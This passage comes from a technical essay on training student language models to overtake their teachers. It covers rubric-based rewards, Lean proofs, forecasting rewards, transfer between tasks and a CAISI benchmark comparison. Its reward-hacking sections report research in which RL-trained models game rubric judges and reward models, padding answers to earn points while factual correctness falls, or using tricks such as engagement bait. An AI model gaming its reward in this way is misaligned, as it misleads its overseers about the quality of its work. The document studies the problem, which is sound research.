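where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. As Gunjal and colleagues point out, a rubric with a single criterion that a program can decide is the same thing as RLVR.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit doctors use for dissolved salts), but the reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the total weight is $2\times1.0+3\times0.7+0.3+0.9=5.3$.

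Suppose the student applies the formula correctly and uses the patient's data, but recommends all 780 at once and mentions no risk. This answer meets one essential and one important criterion, for a reward of $1.7/5.3\approx0.32$. Another important criterion requires the calculation and then the reduced dose. If the judge gives credit for the calculation alone, the reward rises to 0.45. A doctor would reject this answer outright, but a rubric adds up points, so a dangerous answer can earn nearly half of them.

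In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single mark out of ten. This worked better than adding up the weights, and the rubric scores in the next table come from this version.

### Results on medical and research questions

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained students on 3,500 of them and tested on another 1,000.

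| What the student learned from | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Copying experts' answers | 20.4 |
| A judge's mark out of ten | 23.9 |
| A judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubrics a model wrote with reference answers | 35.9 |

Most of the gain over the plain mark came from having a reference answer, and turning that answer into a rubric added about four more points. Model-written rubrics did as well as human-written ones and cost less, because a model can write 20,000 of them quickly.

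These scores need some discounting because HealthBench also awards points by rubric. A student that learns to mention everything a rubric might ask for will score well even if its answers get worse in other ways. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the students in both training and the test. Rubric training did raise scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% in relative terms compared with the plain mark. This gain is much smaller, but the student can't have got it by writing answers that a grading model favours.

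A rubric can also train a student without a judge. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how much a model improves when it can see the rubric before answering. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 33% to 78% of the available points on medical questions, so it could meet many criteria that it missed without the rubric.

The researchers then used on-policy distillation, with a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. They gave the rubric only to the teacher.

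One study compared self-distillation with GRPO and a judge, using four Qwen models and two tests each in medicine and science. Students gained an average of 6.1 points from self-distillation and 5.9 from GRPO on medical questions, and 4.9 and 4.5 points on science questions. Of the four tests, the closest to writing a research report is ResearchQA, a science test made up of scholarly questions based on survey articles. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 59.6% on it before training, 68.2% after self-distillation and 69.3% after GRPO.

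Rezaei and colleagues read these results as a tie, and found that GRPO could win with a stronger and more expensive judge. Self-distillation is cheaper, as GRPO needed about a million judge calls for the medical questions alone. Self-distillation is still a form of copying, so the student is still limited, but the limit is now how well the teacher performs when it can see the rubric. The students remained well below that limit. On new medical questions from the same source as its training data, the 7-billion-parameter student gained 11.9 points, about a quarter of the gain from seeing the rubric.

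### When the rubric leaves things out

Suppose a rubric covers a share $c$ of what makes an answer good. Overall quality is then

$$Q=c\,q_{\text{covered}}+(1-c)\,q_{\text{uncovered}}.$$

The checked and unchecked parts of the task both start at a score of 0.5. Training raises the checked part to 0.9, while the unchecked part falls to 0.3, perhaps because the student pads its answers with whatever earns points.

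| Share of quality the rubric covers | Overall quality before | Overall quality after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The rubric score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in all three rows, even where quality falls. If the teacher's overall quality is 0.6, the student overtakes the teacher when the rubric covers 60% of what matters and falls further behind when the rubric covers 30%.

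Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a real case that resembles the bottom row. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then compared the trained model's answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

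The panel also rated the answers on seven-point scales. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The panel can be wrong too, and its three language models may share a preference for short answers, though that preference wouldn't easily explain the drop in factual correctness.

The rubrics' weighting is the likely cause. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require a claim to be true, or something undesirable to be absent, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first group that the student met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these are correlations from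 single training runs.

Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues saw a sign of this when they removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics and the student's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect models are bad at predicting which mistakes a student will make.

The judge's errors also make training worse. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and examined the criteria on which the student had newly begun to earn credit. On medical questions, the full panel rejected 39% of these credits at the start of training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the student trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, the pattern of over-optimization described earlier.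 About a third of the wrong credits were for criteria with several requirements, where the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them, as in the bicarbonate example.

*Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so part of the gains it reports may come from this kind of error. But the effect depends on how long training runs, and the two studies used different rubrics.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step. This can stop a student from fixating on particular criteria, but it can't protect qualities that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a student begins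 to exploit them.

### Who wrote the criteria

If the teacher writes the rubric, the student can learn to meet its criteria more reliably than the teacher does. The models in Rezaei and colleagues' study earned 31 to 46 more points when they could see the rubric, so there is plenty of room for this improvement. But the student gets no reward for good qualities that the rubric omits, and it is rewarded for following the rubric's mistakes.

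Gunjal and colleagues measured how much the choice of rubric writer affects the student's score. Without reference answers, the student scored 34.2% with rubrics by GPT-4o and 31.9% with rubrics by a Qwen model of the student's own size, so a much stronger writer added only about two points. Even the small model's rubrics did far better than a judge's mark given without a rubric (23.9%). When o3-mini wrote the rubrics, giving it a reference answer raised the student's score from 32.4% to 35.9%, so information from outside the writer helped more than a stronger writer did.

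As with answer keys, reference answers can tell the student something its teacher doesn't know only if the teacher didn't write them.

A follower could need far fewer exchanges with a rival's model to get rubrics than to have it grade answers, because one rubric can be used to grade any number of answers to a question. Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on 32,325 medical and science questions using GRPO, which required about 2.6 million gradings. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have been far too few for that much grading, but enough to write four rubrics for every question. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it used any of the exchanges to write rubrics.

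### Formal proof

Proofs in prose need a judge, but a student can also write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step and rejects any that are invalid. This check doesn't depend on the teacher's opinion, so a student that writes Lean proofs can overtake its teacher, just as one that trains on contest problems can.

The weak point is the translation of the original problem into Lean. If the translation assumes by mistake that a number is both even and odd, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

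Translation errors also affect important results. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the human-readable proof would remain unchecked.

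There is a similar dispute over OpenAI's announcement about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. In his blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that the Lean-checked result is much weaker than what OpenAI announced. He says it proves a kind of existence that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. Lean can't settle this, because the disagreement is about which statement needed to be proved.

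Formalising proofs is becoming easier, at least for companies with strong models. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

### Proofs graded by a trained judge

Most proofs are in ordinary prose, and a developer can train a judge to mark them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how DeepSeek did this:

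1. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs for problems from a collection of 17,503, mostly from mathematics contests.
2. Mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs. A complete proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.
3. A judge learned by reinforcement learning to list each proof's flaws and predict the mark. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the mathematicians'.
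4. A second judge learned to check whether the flaws that the first one listed were real.
5. The student trained by GRPO, with the first judge's marks as the main part of its reward.

Without the second judge, the first could have predicted the right mark while inventing the flaws it reported. Adding the second judge raised the average quality of the first judge's reviews from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the second judge itself, and did not change the accuracy of the marks.

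The student also had to review its own proof. The proof's mark made up 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the review 24%. A student that wrote a worthless proof earned nothing if it called the proof perfect, and 0.24 if it correctly identified what was wrong. This encouraged the student to find and fix its own mistakes before submitting.

As the student improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and marking by hand took longer. For the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced the mathematicians with many automatic reviews of each proof, in which a second judge had to confirm any flaw the first one found. If the judge detects a particular gap in only one reading out of 20, and the readings are independent, at least one of 64 readings will find it $1-0.95^{64}\approx96\%$ of the time. But more readings won't help if the judge never detects that kind of gap, just as more votes won't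 correct a false theorem that the teacher consistently accepts.

Using a lot of computation at test time, the finished model solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the judge's opinion. Human grades on a sample, extended by repeated automatic grading, can therefore bring a model to a very high level in a field where no program can check the answer.

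Shao and colleagues weren't trying to beat a teacher. Their method would be hard to apply to essays because the second judge depends on objections that experts can agree are valid or invalid.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of proofs by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

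OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. These 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts, but they include only the problems found in the first few days. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

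An earlier trial shows that a developer's own confidence is a poor check. In February, OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. At least five were probably right, but OpenAI had been confident about one that experts judged to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. When OpenAI published ten further results in August, each came with a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

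Research mathematics can therefore be checked automatically only where somebody has formalised it. A developer could train a student on the October proofs that Lean accepts and be fairly sure of their quality. It would need judges or experts to read the rest, much as it does for essays. Training only on the formalised proofs would also favour the areas of mathematics that are easiest to formalise.

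### Truth that arrives late

Questions about the future have right answers that don't depend on any teacher. *Future-as-Label* (2026) extends RLVR to these questions by delaying the reward. The student gives a probability, and the developer stores it and computes the reward once the outcome is known.

A common reward is the negative Brier score, $-(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, a forecaster scores best by reporting the probability it actually believes. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% loses $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$ on average, while a forecast of 90% loses 0.25.

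Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and related news headlines. It matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a much stronger general model. The researchers estimated a return of more than 10% from simulated betting on Polymarket. There is no sign that o1 was the model's teacher, so this isn't strictly a case of a student overtaking its teacher. But it shows that a small model can catch up with a stronger one on a task where predictions can be checked against real outcomes.

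Having many questions makes the delay before outcomes are known less of an obstacle. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates an average of 2,047 questions a day from many sources and updates the student as the outcomes come in. Three open models improved over successive days of this training. A developer can also use past events, as long as the student can't look up the results. *AlphaBet* (2026) prevents this by limiting the student's research tools to what was available on the date of the forecast.

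Noise is harder to deal with. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time, and a good forecast then earns a bad score. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews work in which training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5–10%, but the models tended to drift toward predictions of 0% or 100% if training went on too long.

GRPO can make this worse, even though the Brier score rewards honesty. *AlphaBet* cites a 2025 result that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can produce overconfident forecasts. Suppose the student gives two answers, forecasting 70% and 90%, for an event whose true chance is 70%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores better, and if it doesn't, the 70% forecast scores much better. But with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation always gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the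 other −1, however large the difference between their scores. The 90% forecast scores better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is $0.7-0.3=+0.4$. Without the division, the 70% forecast would have the higher average advantage.

Forecasting works as a training task because thousands of small questions resolve within days or weeks. The same approach should in principle work for other questions whose answers come later, such as whether a treatment helps or a research idea succeeds, but these take months or years to resolve and there are far fewer of them. Until they resolve, a developer has to rely on a judge's guess about the outcome.

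## Whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to other tasks

A student that overtakes its teacher in mathematics might also become a better writer, even if nobody judges its essays. People who practise proofs may get better at spotting gaps in other arguments, and the same could be true of models. If so, a follower could improve its student's essays by training it on more remainder problems, and it wouldn't matter much that the quality of writing is hard to check.

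Carry-over is how much training changes a model's score on tasks it did not train on. A student model can gain some carry-over to essays and still not overtake its teacher. If readers give the teacher's essays 80 points on average and the student's 70, the student has to gain more than ten. Strong teachers have usually had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) too, so their essay scores already include any benefit from it.

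How much skill carries over depends on whether the new task is also checkable (programming after training on mathematics), tests knowledge (giving the date of a treaty) or is open-ended (writing an essay about the treaty).

### From one checkable task to another

Training on one kind of checkable task can substantially improve a model's performance on others. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one category of puzzles and tested it on others, with three runs for each test. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8%, although it did poorly at the games themselves. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks raised the scores of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code by 4.7 to 20 points on six outside benchmarks. On one of these, where each task takes hours, the model went from solving 1 task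 in 20 to 5 in 20.

Studies disagree about how well skill in mathematics and code carries over to other tasks. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that training on either mathematics or code improved the other. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that mathematics carried over well and that code carried over much less.

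Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO and a checker. The table shows scores in per cent before and after training.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
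|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Medical exam questions (HEAD-QA) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
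| Recognising invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

The Qwen model had only been pre-trained, while Gemma had also been trained to follow instructions. That may be why Qwen had more to gain from further training of any kind, but it is hard to be sure from only two models.

Some apparent carry-over is only the model learning to format its answers. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55% after fine-tuning on examples of a different task, and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the low starting score largely to answers that weren't in the format the grading program required.

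### Knowledge questions

A checker can reward a student model for recalling a fact it already knows, but practice on remainder problems can't teach it when the Treaty of Versailles came into force. The studies mostly support this after accounting for formatting.

Aggarwal and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics and physics problems with complicated answers, and its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 18.1% to 43.6%. These questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and a model that scores lower is probably failing to answer in the required form. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model with their own prompts, and it scored 43.4% both before and after they trained it on mathematics with a checker. Most of the 25-point gain in the first study was therefore probably not new knowledge of science.

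The medical exam is a cleaner test because Cheng and colleagues scored it from the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers, so neither model had to write anything. Both models' scores changed by less than a point.

The format of the training problems also matters. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same model on multiple-choice questions about the same subjects, it reached only 29.3% on GPQA-Diamond, which is also multiple-choice. They suspect it learned to work backward from the options, which earns the reward without practising how to derive the answer.

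### Essays and conversation

Yin and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. They kept the training method and the number of prompts (5,000) fixed, and changed only the source of the prompts and what scored the answers. The reward model was trained on people's preferences and was not given correct answers. The two right-hand columns of the table show win rates, in per cent, as judged by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model.

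| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | MATH-500 | General chat (AlpacaEval) | Hard prompts (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, scored by a checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, scored by the reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, scored by the reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on 5,000 mathematics problems made the base model much better at general chat. But the base model had never learned to answer users, so almost any training that rewards complete, relevant answers would probably have helped. General-Reasoner, trained from the same base model on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3 on general chat, almost exactly the same as the model trained on mathematics.

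Skill carried over more strongly from chat to mathematics than from mathematics to chat. The model trained only on chat did about as well on MATH-500 as the one trained on mathematics with a checker, perhaps because the reward model had learned something about correctness. On the harder AIME problems, the model trained with the checker scored slightly higher, 14.3% to 11.7%.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) also found that models other groups had trained for mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on average, across three chat tests and one creative writing test, than models that had learned to think before answering ordinary requests. The latter were trained with RLMT, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers and a reward model then scores the answer. People also compared some of the answers, and their judgments supported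 the model judges' finding that thinking helped.

The figures for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model show what improved its writing. WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, is scored from −100 to 100, and the creative writing test from 0 to 100.

| Training of the base model | WildBench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | −65.8 | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 4.9 | 53.2 |
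| RLMT alone | 22.2 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers | 12.0 | 69.5 |
| The same fine-tuning, then RLMT | 31.0 | 65.7 |

The comparison is rough because a different group trained the mathematics model, but practice on mathematics improved creative writing about as much as RLMT alone did. Copying a stronger model's answers to about 6,000 prompts improved it far more. RLMT after copying lowered the writing score, although it raised the score of a similarly sized Llama model from 75.1 to 80.9. On these numbers, a weaker model still gets most of its improvement in writing from copying a stronger one.

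*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* gives the best evidence that skill from checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. This 2026 study used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on a word-association puzzle. All three improved at story writing, understanding humour and interpreting metaphors, none of which resembled the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the tasks that needed an opinion. The result suggests that the choice of checkable task matters, and that a puzzle about word meanings may improve a model's writing more than algebra does. But the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and small models can improve a lot before they approach a strong teacher.

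### What might carry over

Longer reasoning is the most obvious candidate for a skill that carries over. RLVR teaches models to work through a problem at length before answering, and if that habit were useful everywhere, models that reason first should also write better. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that reason first with similar models that don't. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reasoning raised the score on AIME 2025 from 24.6% to 73.9%, but on WritingBench, a writing test, only from 78.2 to 79.1. DeepSeek's models showed the same pattern.

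Reasoning can also make a model worse at subjective tasks. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), a Mistral model that was weaker at mathematics did better on every task when it reasoned first, while a Qwen model that was stronger at mathematics improved on some tasks and got worse on others. RLMT shows that reasoning can help with chat when the reward comes from chat, so the Qwen model seems to have lacked a suitable kind of reasoning for the tasks it got worse on. Reasoning is more useful when a model moves from one checkable task to another. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained models to act in simulated environments. One model did better in its training environment when trained without reasoning (77% success against 73%), but models trained without reasoning generally did worse in new environments.

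If the gains come from self-correction, they should carry over to fewer tasks. A model that gets 43 for the remainder problem can recompute it another way and notice that the answers conflict. To improve an essay, it first has to recognise that a paragraph is weak. Liu and colleagues had Claude label the steps in models' reasoning, and found that checking and backtracking were common and useful in mathematics but largely absent in writing, where the models mostly made plans.

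Researchers then trained a model directly to correct its own writing. One model wrote drafts, a judge criticised them, and the writer revised them. The training examples presented the judge's criticism as the writer's own thoughts. Training on 3,000 of these examples raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's WritingBench score from 71.8 to 80.7, and reinforcement learning with a judge then raised it to 83.8. So self-correction can work for writing, but here a judge had to supply the criticism. It should help most with faults that a reader can point to, such as a wrong date or a repeated paragraph.

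A model that has learned to keep testing a program until it works may also keep searching for a source until it finds one when it writes a research report. But the evidence so far comes from programming, and in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* the training tasks and their reward favoured every behaviour that changed. Even if this persistence carried over, it would improve a report's sources more than its argument.

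Cheng and colleagues offer a more general account, in which training changes how often a model picks each approach. Let $F$ be the approaches that practice favours and $W$ the approaches that work on a new task. In a simplified model, after long training,

$$P_{\text{after}}(W)=\frac{P_{\text{before}}(F\cap W)}{P_{\text{before}}(F)}.$$

Suppose a model deduces a conclusion from stated premises 50% of the time, works through cases 30% of the time, and weighs conflicting interpretations 20% of the time. If training on mathematics removed the third approach and kept the other two in the same proportion, the model's chance of choosing well on a problem that needs deduction would rise from 50% to $0.5/0.8=62.5\%$. On an essay that needs it to weigh interpretations, the chance would fall from 20% to zero. Real training wouldn't remove an approach entirely, but it can help with algebra and harm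 essays in the same way.

Their experiment partly fits this. They had the Qwen model answer each of 240 questions 16 times before training and 16 times after, and the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question, so training didn't only narrow the range.

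### What the training costs

The Qwen model that Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics lost about seven points on following instructions and about seven on recognising invented facts. It also became worse at refusing harmful requests, falling from 74.0% to 66.3% on one test. Gemma lost only about one point on each of these.

Copying a larger model's solutions harmed other skills much more than reinforcement learning did. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the Qwen model on a larger Qwen model's correct mathematics solutions. It scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, against 33.1% after reinforcement learning, but its score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 22.0%. It scored exactly zero on two other tests, which suggests that it had stopped answering in the form they required, so part of the damage may be easy to repair. A follower that starts by copying mathematics has to make up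 for such losses with broader training.

Writing can also become more uniform. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, the variety of the smallest model's vocabulary on a word-generation test fell by half, and the middle-sized model's fell by about a third, though their stories scored higher. Models can also learn to exploit the reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models without a reasoning step learned to raise their scores with bullet points, while models that reasoned first learned subtler tricks such as engagement bait.

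### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies compares a student's open-ended work with its own teacher's after training on checkable tasks alone. A decisive experiment would do the following:

1. Distil a teacher into a student large enough to write almost as well as it does.
2. Keep one copy of the student unchanged, and train another only on mathematics and code, with checkers and no judge.
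3. Have all three models write essays, advice and research reports on the same new prompts, at similar lengths.
4. Have people who don't know which model wrote what choose between the answers in pairs, and have experts count the factual errors.

The unchanged copy separates carry-over from what the student had already learned by copying. Any reward model in step 2 would spoil the comparison by introducing human preferences about writing. Human readers matter because model judges disagree so much about the size of an effect. When Yin and colleagues switched to Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge of the same general chat answers, the win rate of the model trained on mathematics fell from 29.9% to 8.9%, though the models stayed in the same order.

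If readers preferred the trained student's work to its teacher's in 55% of about 400 comparisons, the student would very probably have overtaken its teacher at writing without any signal about writing, and the fourth premise would no longer be a reason to expect the teacher to stay ahead. If the student beat only its unchanged copy, some skill would have carried over, but too little to take the student past its teacher.

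## How follower models compare with their sources, by kind of task

Comparing released models is less controlled than running an experiment, but it shows what followers achieve with full-scale training. If the four premises hold, followers should match or beat the American models in mathematics and code, and trail them in writing and other open-ended work.

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, with an overall rating in the last row.

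| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 32 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 73 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 41 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 87 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | – | 63 | 46 |
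| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 90 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 92 | 94 | 96 |
| All five fields | Estimated rating | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

The security benchmark has 285 difficult hacking challenges, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of them. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. In ARC-AGI-2, it has to solve puzzles by working out a rule from examples. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are held out, meaning their problems are not public.

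DeepSeek V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests, by 5, 1 and 2 points, as expected if followers overtake their sources on checkable tasks. But its worst results were also on checkable tasks, including code. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on security, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, and Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the same three. A program can mark these tests, since a hacking attempt succeeds or fails, a rewritten tool can be checked against the original, and an ARC puzzle has a definite solution.

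CAISI combines the scores with a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } i\text{ solves task } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 200 points triple the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. On this basis CAISI puts DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier.

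The formula gives each model a single ability score for all tasks, so a model with a lower rating should do worse on every kind of task. DeepSeek's wins over Opus 4.6 in mathematics don't fit that assumption. CAISI also gives each of the five fields equal weight, and a suite with more mathematics would probably have shown a shorter lag.

An earlier evaluation found a similar pattern. In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost all of them, and the gap was largest in software engineering and security, where it solved over 20% more tasks. The announcement quoted the US commerce secretary saying "American AI dominates", so readers may want to allow for some national interest in the result, though the 2026 evaluation does report DeepSeek's wins in mathematics and on cost.

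### Why checkable tasks show the widest gaps

One possible explanation is that DeepSeek does well on problems that were public before it trained. Tests can mark both coding benchmarks, but only SWE-bench Verified is public. DeepSeek was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points behind on PortBench.

GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's own small model, scored 32 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek V4 scored 30 points lower. Opus 4.6 dropped by 19 points and GPT-5.5 by only 3. Models that weren't trained on a rival's outputs can therefore also show a large drop, and PortBench may simply be harder for weaker models. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini scored within 3 points of each other on every benchmark outside mathematics that both completed. In mathematics, DeepSeek was ahead by 3 to 7 points.

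DeepSeek was furthest behind GPT-5.5 on the security challenges. CAISI took these from an existing training platform run by Arizona State University and doesn't list them as held-out, so the use of public problems can't explain that result either.

Scarce practice environments better explain the security results. A contest problem needs only a question and a numerical answer, whereas a hacking challenge needs a working system for the model to attack. This explanation is weaker for PortBench, since models can practise on plenty of public command-line tools, and weaker still for ARC puzzles, which need no environment.

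Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability, as in the earlier example of a 100-step solution. This could explain much of the gap on PortBench and the security challenges, for which CAISI allowed twice as many tokens as for SWE-bench Verified. It can't explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles are short.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how close a model appears to the frontier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely. If a developer reports only the tests on which its model does well, the model will look closer to the frontier than it is. The choice of benchmarks explains why the two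 sets of results differ, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek does worse on PortBench than on contest mathematics.

None of these explanations accounts for all three gaps. Contest mathematics suits a follower because the problems are public, short and easy to check. GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice science questions have the same advantages, and DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 on them by only 1 point. The three tests with the widest gaps each lack at least one of these advantages. Outside mathematics, DeepSeek led Opus 4.6 only on FrontierScience, by 2 points.

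### What more post-training did for Kimi

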